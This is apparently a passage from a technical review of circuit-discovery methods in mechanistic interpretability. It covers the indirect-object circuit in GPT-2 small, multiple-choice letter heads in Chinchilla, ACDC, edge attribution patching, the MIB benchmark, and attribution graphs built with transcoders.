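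Induction heads rely on earlier heads that record which token came before each position. Once Wang and colleagues had identified the induction heads, they knew to look for heads that affect the induction heads' keys. They found two, 2.2 and 4.11, and both attend mainly to the previous token.

Another intervention supported the inferred role of the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads are therefore the main source of the position signal. Wang and colleagues said they lacked time to check whether the duplicate token heads' weights compare tokens with each other. They also did not work out how induction heads,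 known for predicting the next token, supply a position instead.

From input to output, the proposed mechanism detects the repeated name, tells the last position to avoid it, and copies the name that remains.

### Tests of the circuit

The finished circuit contains 26 heads, which make up 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. Some citations give the total as 28 because the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* does. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of all other heads with their averages on the three-name sentences.

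They found that the circuit was reasonably faithful. Its average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87 per cent of the model's performance.

To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal created a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

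To test minimality, the researchers checked whether each of the 26 heads made a difference in at least one situation. All of them did, but the threshold was low. Some heads changed the logit difference by little more than 1 per cent of its original value, and only after they had removed other heads.

A smaller circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have preferred the less complete circuit. The larger circuit includes eight backup heads, which take over the copying when researchers disable the name movers.

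None of these tests removed the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer had little effect, but disabling all of them at once gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The MLPs evidently do something essential, but the backward search could not reveal what it is because it included only attention heads as senders.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the subject rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, as a control, the share was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

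### Later work on the circuit

Researchers have since questioned the 87 per cent figure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that it compares averages, so prompts on which the circuit outperforms the model can cancel out those on which it does worse. Miller and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching paths but tested it by replacing whole components, which affects many more paths. They found that faithfulness scores for this circuit and others depend heavily on such choices, so the 87 per cent figure describes the circuit under one particular test.

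*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) supports the broad picture. It studied the task in six models, including versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, and reports that removing a small part of the activations at both the second mention of the subject and the last token reduced performance to near chance. The S-inhibition heads connect these two positions. In GPT-2 small, removing that part at the second mention alone was enough.

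The idea of a single circuit has held up less well. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also start from components that directly affect the logits and work upstream, but they trace each prompt separately. At each head, they look for the earlier outputs that caused it to attend where it did. Their circuits overlap heavily with those found by path patching. However, the prompts fall into clusters, and the same heads receive different signals in different clusters. In GPT-2, these differences depend largely on the order of the names. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with both orders, so their circuit may combine more than one way of identifying the right name.

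Later studies disagree on how well GPT-2 small performs the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counted 640 errors on 60,000 prompts, or about 1 per cent, which is close to the original result. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the model preferred the right name only 57 per cent of the time. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but it matters because a trace from the output can explain only the behaviour that the researcher's prompts elicit.

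### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried these methods on a far larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends so that the next token should be one of those letters.

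Choosing the letter proved to be a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 32 per cent of questions right when the researchers compared the scores it gave to the text of each answer, but only 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to give the letter. The large model got 65 and 68 per cent respectively. Lieberum and colleagues set out to explain only how the large model gets from the right answer to the right letter.

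They started with direct logit attribution. From each component's contribution to a letter's logit, they subtracted its average contribution to all four letters. This excluded components that merely make the model answer with a letter. The 45 components that remained important, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

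Direct effects were only a rough guide to total effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not establish why. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a large total effect.

The most informative heads near the output were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right answer's letter and raise its logit. Each letter comes before its answer, and a position can only read from earlier ones, so nothing at the letter can depend on the answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the model has probably already chosen an answer before these heads act and uses them to look up its letter. However, they acknowledge that the position of a later letter could contain information about whether an earlier answer was correct.

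They then used path patching to find what affects these heads' queries, and found three "content gatherers" in layers 19 to 26, including head 18 in layer 24. The content gatherers attend to the end of the right answer's text, and the researchers inferred that they bring information about it to the last token. That would explain why head 18 had such a large total effect. The correct letter heads' values depended on a diffuse set of MLPs that strengthen each letter's identity at its own position.

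Lieberum and colleagues stopped the trace there. They did not find out how the content gatherers form their queries or recognize the right answer, or how the model condenses each answer's text into its final token. Their account covers what happens after the model has picked an answer. It does not cover how the model uses its knowledge upstream to pick one, since they had left knowledge out of the study from the start.

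Their account of the correct letter heads was incomplete too. They suspected that the heads look for the nth item in a list, whatever its label, but this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when they replaced A to D with random capital letters. They also warn that their patching experiments, a form of denoising, find only a cross-section of the circuit, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example.

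Later studies still distinguish choosing an answer from naming its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes the task as predicting the answer's text and then mapping it to a symbol, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two stages of computation. The 2026 paper still describes the evidence for content gatherers as preliminary.

Lieberum and colleagues found the work very labour-intensive because they had to identify and classify the components by hand. They recommended that future research automate as much of it as possible.

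## Automating the backward search with ACDC and gradient methods

Earlier in 2023, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues had automated part of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divide the search for a circuit into three steps. First, the researcher chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it. Second, she decides how finely to divide the network into nodes. Third, she patches connections one at a time, usually starting at the output, and discards those whose patching barely changes the measurement. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step. It does not choose the task or explain what the remaining components do.

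### How ACDC works

The researcher supplies a graph of the network, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC tests a smaller graph by running the model on the original prompts while every removed edge carries its value from the corrupted ones. It then compares the next-token probabilities with the full model's using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

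KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P is the full model's distribution, Q is the smaller graph's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with the complete graph and call it H.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the ones that feed into it.
3. Take the next node in this order.
4. Go through the edges that enter it, usually beginning with those from later layers.
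5. Remove one of these edges from H temporarily.
6. Calculate how much the removal increases the KL divergence from the full model.
7. If the increase is less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
8. When no nodes are left, return H.

Take an invented network with one attention head, one MLP and five edges. With τ at 0.1, a run might go like this:

| Edge on trial | KL before | KL after | Increase | Decision |
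|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| head → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | remove |
| head → MLP | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 | keep |
| input → MLP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | remove |
| input → head | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.84 | keep |

The result is a single path from the input through the head and the MLP to the output. Its KL divergence is 0.11, which is above the threshold τ because τ limits the increase from each removal, not the total.

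A different threshold gives a different circuit. At 0.05, ACDC would keep the edge from the input to the MLP. At 0.6, it would remove the edge from the head to the MLP. Removing the edge from the input to the MLP would then add only 0.35, so ACDC would remove that edge too. Removing the last edge tested would change nothing, so it would also be removed. Only the edge from the MLP to the output would remain, with no connection to the input.

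*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes ACDC as searching upstream only from the edges it has kept. The algorithm as written visits every node, but the outcome is the same. Once a node has no remaining path to the output, removing its incoming edges cannot change the KL divergence, so ACDC removes them all.

### The greater-than task

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. One came from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), in which GPT-2 small was prompted with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model tends to complete the second year with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues attributed this to MLPs in the last layers, which raise the probability of later years, and found earlier components that identify the starting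 year. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year ends in "01", so low numbers are valid completions too.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. The 32,000 figure is much larger than the 2,041 edges given earlier for the same model because the two graphs split attention inputs differently. The earlier count had one attention input per layer, whereas this graph gives each of the layer's 12 heads separate query, key and value inputs.

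This is a large reduction, but the hand-found circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. The run also used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as its metric, not KL divergence. The researchers scored how well ACDC separated the hand-found edges from the rest as they varied the threshold, on a scale where a perfect method would score 1 and guessing about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the probability difference. The 68-edge circuit therefore shows what ACDC can do at a good setting, but a researcher studying a new task would have no hand-found circuit to help choose that setting.

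ACDC needs a separate trial for every edge. Conmy and colleagues report that a run on indirect object identification took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, using a simpler graph without separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### The choice of threshold and metric

On indirect object identification, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It left out the negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and found negative heads, but it also kept several heads that are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

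The effect on behaviour can be large. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a small four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. They measured the average logit difference between the right name and wrong ones:

| Graph | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
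| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the one researchers found by hand, and both favour a wrong name on average. The larger ACDC circuit is much closer to the model's behaviour, but the 34-edge circuit would look better if agreement with the hand-found circuit were the only test.

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because a search for the highest logit difference can produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. The search also discards components that work against the right answer. On indirect object identification, it found no negative heads at any threshold. KL divergence penalizes any departure from the model's output, but even then the negative heads appeared only at very low thresholds.

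### Two sufficient causes

ACDC also has trouble when either of two components would be enough to produce an effect. Suppose two heads produce x and y, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an MLP combines them as

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if either head produces 1 and 0 otherwise, so the MLP acts as an OR gate.

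ACDC starts with both heads at 1. If it corrupts x first, the output remains 1, so it removes x's edge. Corrupting y then reduces the output to 0, so it keeps y. If it had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. Either circuit gives the right output on these prompts but omits the model's other way of producing it.

A method that tests each edge separately against the intact model does worse. Removing x or y alone doesn't change the output, so the method discards both, although the output falls to 0 without them. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with such a gate and found that ACDC kept one input, while an older method that ranks components by their gradients kept neither.

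If the search instead starts from the corrupted run and restores clean activations, both heads and the output begin at 0. Restoring either head raises the output to 1, so the researcher finds both. This approach fails on an AND gate, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, because restoring only one input leaves the output unchanged. ACDC would find both inputs there, since corrupting either one changes the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, corrupting activations can miss part of an OR gate, restoring them can miss part of an AND gate, and both methods find inputs whose effects add up.

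The same paper shows that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score even if the other input is missing. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found suggest that something similar happens in trained models.

The order of visits also mattered in one experiment by Conmy and colleagues. In a two-layer model that continues repeated phrases, ACDC gave better results when it visited the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest. These numbers are only labels, so a researcher has no principled way to choose the order in advance.

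### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the separate trials with an estimate that covers every edge at once. They call the method edge attribution patching. The score of an edge is

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation that the edge carries, L is the metric, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula assumes that the metric changes along a straight line as the activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one.

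For example, suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.4, −0.2). The change in activation is (−2, 0.5), so the score is −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9. The method predicts that corrupting this edge would reduce the logit difference by 0.9.

One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients. These are enough to score every edge because a component's input is a sum, so all the edges that enter it have the same gradient. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep as many from the top as they want. The number of passes does not grow with the number of edges, although each pass takes longer in a larger model.

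On two of three tasks, the method recovered the hand-found circuit better than ACDC did, even though its scores were poor estimates of what patching would do. On the Python task, the estimated effects explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the method only needs to put edges in roughly the right order, not to estimate their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges their method had kept could improve the result, and they recommend using the two together.

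### Vanishing gradients

The estimate fails completely where the gradient is zero. This happens when the metric is KL divergence from the full model. The clean run is the full model, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives every edge a score of zero. Edge attribution patching therefore cannot use the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC.

The OR gate causes the same problem with any metric. When both heads are at 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so a small change in either head leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, although corrupting the two heads together would reduce the output to 0.

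*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduces a version that uses integrated gradients, a technique for adding up gradients along a path between two inputs. The researcher runs the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, which she makes by mixing their token embeddings. She averages the gradients from these runs and uses the average in place of the single gradient:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e at blend k/m, for k = 1 to m

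At blend k/m, the embeddings are k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The paper uses m = 5, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as long, but that time still does not depend on the number of edges.

If both heads in the OR gate rise evenly from 0 to 1, the five blends put them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The output's gradient with respect to each head is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, so each head has a score of −0.4, and the method finds both. It also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts give outputs that differ from the clean run's.

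On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from the new version were at least as faithful as those from the original. One of the largest differences was on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". On this task, the original method found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Its smaller circuits lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task requires, and many of the heads they included had no connection to the input. At 100 or 200 edges, removing the disconnected parts left an empty circuit.

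Integrated gradients were better at picking out the few most important edges, but they did not consistently estimate each edge's effect more accurately. They also fell short on indirect object identification, where both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Benchmark results

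Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks and models. Instead of judging one circuit, they test each method at sizes from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. One of their scores is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Some of the results are:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
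|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average, though the simpler version did better on some tasks. Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC, so the benchmark does not show whether its step-by-step search finds better circuits than scoring all the edges together.

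Patching each edge directly measures the effects that the gradient methods estimate, yet it performed far worse than they did on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also point out that measuring each edge alone may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. The OR gate is an extreme case of this.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that several of the gains came from making existing scores more reliable. One team averaged the scores of different methods. Another filtered out edges that helped on some examples of a task but hurt on others. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method matched the best on indirect object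 identification in GPT-2 small, but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not much better than random edges.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) still describes integrated gradients as generally the strongest automated method on the benchmark. Researchers are also working on its weaknesses. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the straight-line estimate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) concerns the need for corrupted prompts, which are easy to make for templated sentences but much harder to make for ordinary text or multi-step tasks.

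### Chaining and scoring

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another review, contrasts ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, with edge attribution patching, which scores them all at once. Both are backward searches in the sense that the researcher starts from a known output and looks for its causes. Every edge's score, even in the first layer, measures its effect on that output.

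But scoring all the edges at once is not backward chaining, which uses what is known about one stage to infer the stage before it. Wang and colleagues knew that the name movers copy whatever they attend to, so they looked for components that direct that attention. Edge attribution patching scores an edge in layer 2 the same way regardless of what the later layers are found to do. ACDC is closer to chaining, since its decisions about later edges affect its tests of earlier ones, but it also uses no information about what any component does.

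A researcher can restore part of the backward order when turning scores into a circuit. Keeping the highest-scoring edges may leave fragments with no route from input to output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore uses a greedy search. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the search starts with the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far, so every edge has a route to the output. The order affects which edges the researcher selects, but not their scores.

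The researcher still has to work out what the selected components do, and she can start from either the input or the output. Conmy and colleagues describe a project that used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC searched backward from the output, but they explain the circuit starting from the input. Early components process the name, middle-layer heads carry information from it to the word "is", and later heads read from there to produce the pronoun. The project's researchers then checked the attention patterns in an ordinary run of the model and found that the heads did attend to those words.

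## Attribution graphs, calculated backward and read in either direction

Whole attention heads and MLPs are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. Many single neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore first replace the MLPs with features, units that ideally each represent one property, such as a mention of Texas. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much the tokens and features on one prompt contribute to each other and to the logits.

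The arrows in an attribution graph run from the prompt up to the answer, but researchers calculate each connection backward from its target and choose which features to keep by their influence on the output. A reader can follow the finished graph from either end.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input from the residual stream and learns to reproduce the MLP's output using features. A penalty during training pushes most feature activations to zero on any given input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

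Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features each read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the calculation is

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x is the residual stream, E holds the encoder vectors, a is the list of feature activations, D holds the decoder vectors, and ŷ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

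The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. With transcoders that each write to only one layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the chain. But the one-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph leaves out stages of the mechanism with no visible gap.

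Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Small errors in early layers add up in later ones.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version, the local replacement model. At each layer and position, they add an error node that supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did.

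The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because of the corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by making the same change inside both. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the models diverged over further layers.

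### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and logits. With attention and normalization fixed, the effect of one feature's output on another's input is linear, so a single number can describe it:

edge = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t)

The source feature s has activation a_s and a decoder vector d_s,ℓ for each layer ℓ it writes to before the target. The target feature t has encoder vector e_t. J_ℓ is the Jacobian from the residual stream at layer ℓ to the target. It covers every route through attention heads and the residual stream, but excludes routes through other features, which appear in the graph as chains of edges.

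Suppose an invented "Italy" feature is active at "Colosseum" with a strength of 5, and its decoder vector is (1, 0.5). A head at the last token puts 0.6 of its attention on "Colosseum" and copies what it finds there unchanged. For a logit, the unembedding vector takes the place of the encoder vector. If the one for "Rome" is (1.5, 1), the edge from "Italy" to the logit is

5 × 0.6 × (1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 6

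The edges into a feature add up to its total input before JumpReLU applies the threshold. A researcher can therefore say what share of that input came from each source. Edge attribution patching scores do not provide these shares.

To find these edges, the software backpropagates from a target's encoder vector toward the input, stopping gradients at every nonlinear component, and multiplies the resulting gradients by what each source writes to the residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that one backward pass yields all the edges into one target, and that the software repeats this for every node. The method that Ameisen and colleagues adapted, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), also starts at the end of a path and works back one node at a time.

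Pushing the source's decoder vector forward to the target would give an edge the same value, because the formula multiplies the same quantities either way. Direction does affect which edges the software calculates. Each feature needs its own backward pass, so for long prompts Ameisen and colleagues start with the logits and keep a queue of the features that most influence the logits. They take the next target from the top of the queue and stop when the graph is large enough. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features in the same way. A feature that responds strongly to the prompt but has little influence on the logits may never get a backward pass.

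### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the logits along all routes. An invented graph for the Colosseum prompt shows how the calculation works. It has two tokens, three features and one logit, and each number is the edge from the node on the left to the node at the top:

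| Source | "Ancient building" | "Italy" | "Say a city" | Logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Colosseum" | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Token "in" | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| "Ancient building" | – | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "Italy" | – | – | 0 | 6 |
| "Say a city" | – | – | – | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The researcher first drops the minus signs from the edge weights and divides each weight by the sum of its column. "Italy" then gets 0.9 of its input from "Colosseum" and 0.1 from "ancient building". "Say a city" gets 0.9 from "in" and 0.1 from "ancient building". The logit gets 0.6 from "Italy" and 0.4 from "say a city".

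To find the influence of a route, she multiplies the shares along it, and then she adds up all the routes. If N is the matrix of shares, N² covers routes of two steps, N³ covers routes of three, and so on:

influence = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

In a graph this small, she can do it by hand:

| Feature | Edge from "Colosseum" | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Ancient building" | 10 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.1 |
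| "Italy" | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| "Say a city" | 0 | 0.4 |

"Ancient building" has the strongest edge from the input but the least influence on the output. The three influences add up to 1.1, of which "Italy" and "say a city" make up 91 per cent. With a cutoff of 95 per cent, she keeps these two and removes "ancient building". The default cutoff of 80 per cent is meant for much larger graphs and would leave only "Italy" here.

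She can check the result by switching features off. Without "ancient building", "Italy" falls from 5 to 4.5 and "say a city" rises from 4 to 4.5, so the logit drops only from 10 to 9.9. Without "Italy", the logit drops to 4. The influence score of 0.1 overstates the importance of "ancient building" because the calculation ignores the signs of the feature's two effects, which nearly cancel.

In real graphs, the researchers also prune the edges. They score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence. Their default settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduce the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. For one prompt about an acronym, a cutoff of 95 per cent left 236 nodes, while the default left 55.

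Influence predicts effects in the original model reasonably well. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features on 20 prompts and found that influence predicted the effect on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72.

### Reading a finished graph from the input

Reading a graph forward shows where a token's information goes, whether it splits, and where it meets information from other tokens.

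Reading the graph forward can also help a researcher interpret the features. In the acronym example, the model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. All three feed the same later features, which promote "D" as the next letter of the acronym. The researchers could treat the three as one group because all that matters here is that the word begins with "D".

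Looking only at what comes next can mislead, however. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they mislabeled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. It actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing which ones activated the feature, but most features can't be tested this completely.

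A researcher who reads a pruned graph forward sees only the features that influenced the chosen output, so she sees less than she would by tracing forward from the input. In the invented example, following "Colosseum" leads her to "Italy" but no longer to "ancient building", even though the token activates that feature more strongly. To see everything that "Colosseum" affects, she would need the full graph, and even that contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which the model answers a question partly because familiar names switch off its "can't answer" features. Because those features are inactive, they don't appear in the graph unless the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

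### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence and never represent Texas. The researchers grouped features in the graph with related meanings by hand.

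A researcher who reads the graph backward from "Austin" first reaches a group of features labelled "say Austin", which promote that word. These depend on "Texas" features and on "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features in turn depend on "Dallas" features, and the "say a capital" features depend on features that respond to the word "capital". The researcher finds the intermediate step, "Texas", because "Austin" depends on it.

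A researcher reading forward can start at "Dallas" and follow the graph to "Texas" and then "say Austin". She can also start at "capital" and reach "say Austin" through "say a capital". Because the two routes are separate until they meet at "say Austin", she can test the prediction that suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital".

Lindsey and colleagues saw this when they tried it in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model answered with capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

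They then replaced the intermediate step with "California" features, which they took from a second prompt about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, although they found that it also uses a shortcut alongside them.

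Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The experiments keep attention patterns fixed and use the same linear connections as the graph, so the first link after a change is almost certain to behave as predicted. A drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" therefore shows little. Changes further along are a better test, especially changes in the model's answer. The interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing had little effect because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

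The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to diffusion models, which generate images from text.

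### Tracing in individual neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and never reproduces the MLP exactly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had often used an MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. They used the activations of individual neurons before this mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

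They also changed how they estimate each neuron's effect. As in an attribution graph, they hold the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the prompt and backpropagate from the output. This takes one backward pass, while the integrated gradients they tested against took ten. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

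These results conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on measures such as interpretability and how much of the computation a graph explains. Arora and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the Anthropic team selected neurons by how active they were. They argue that the team should have used the same gradient-based tracing on neurons as on features. The selection method matters because the most active units may have little influence. In the invented graph, for example, the most active feature had the least influence. But the two teams studied different models and used different measures, so neither result settles which units are better.

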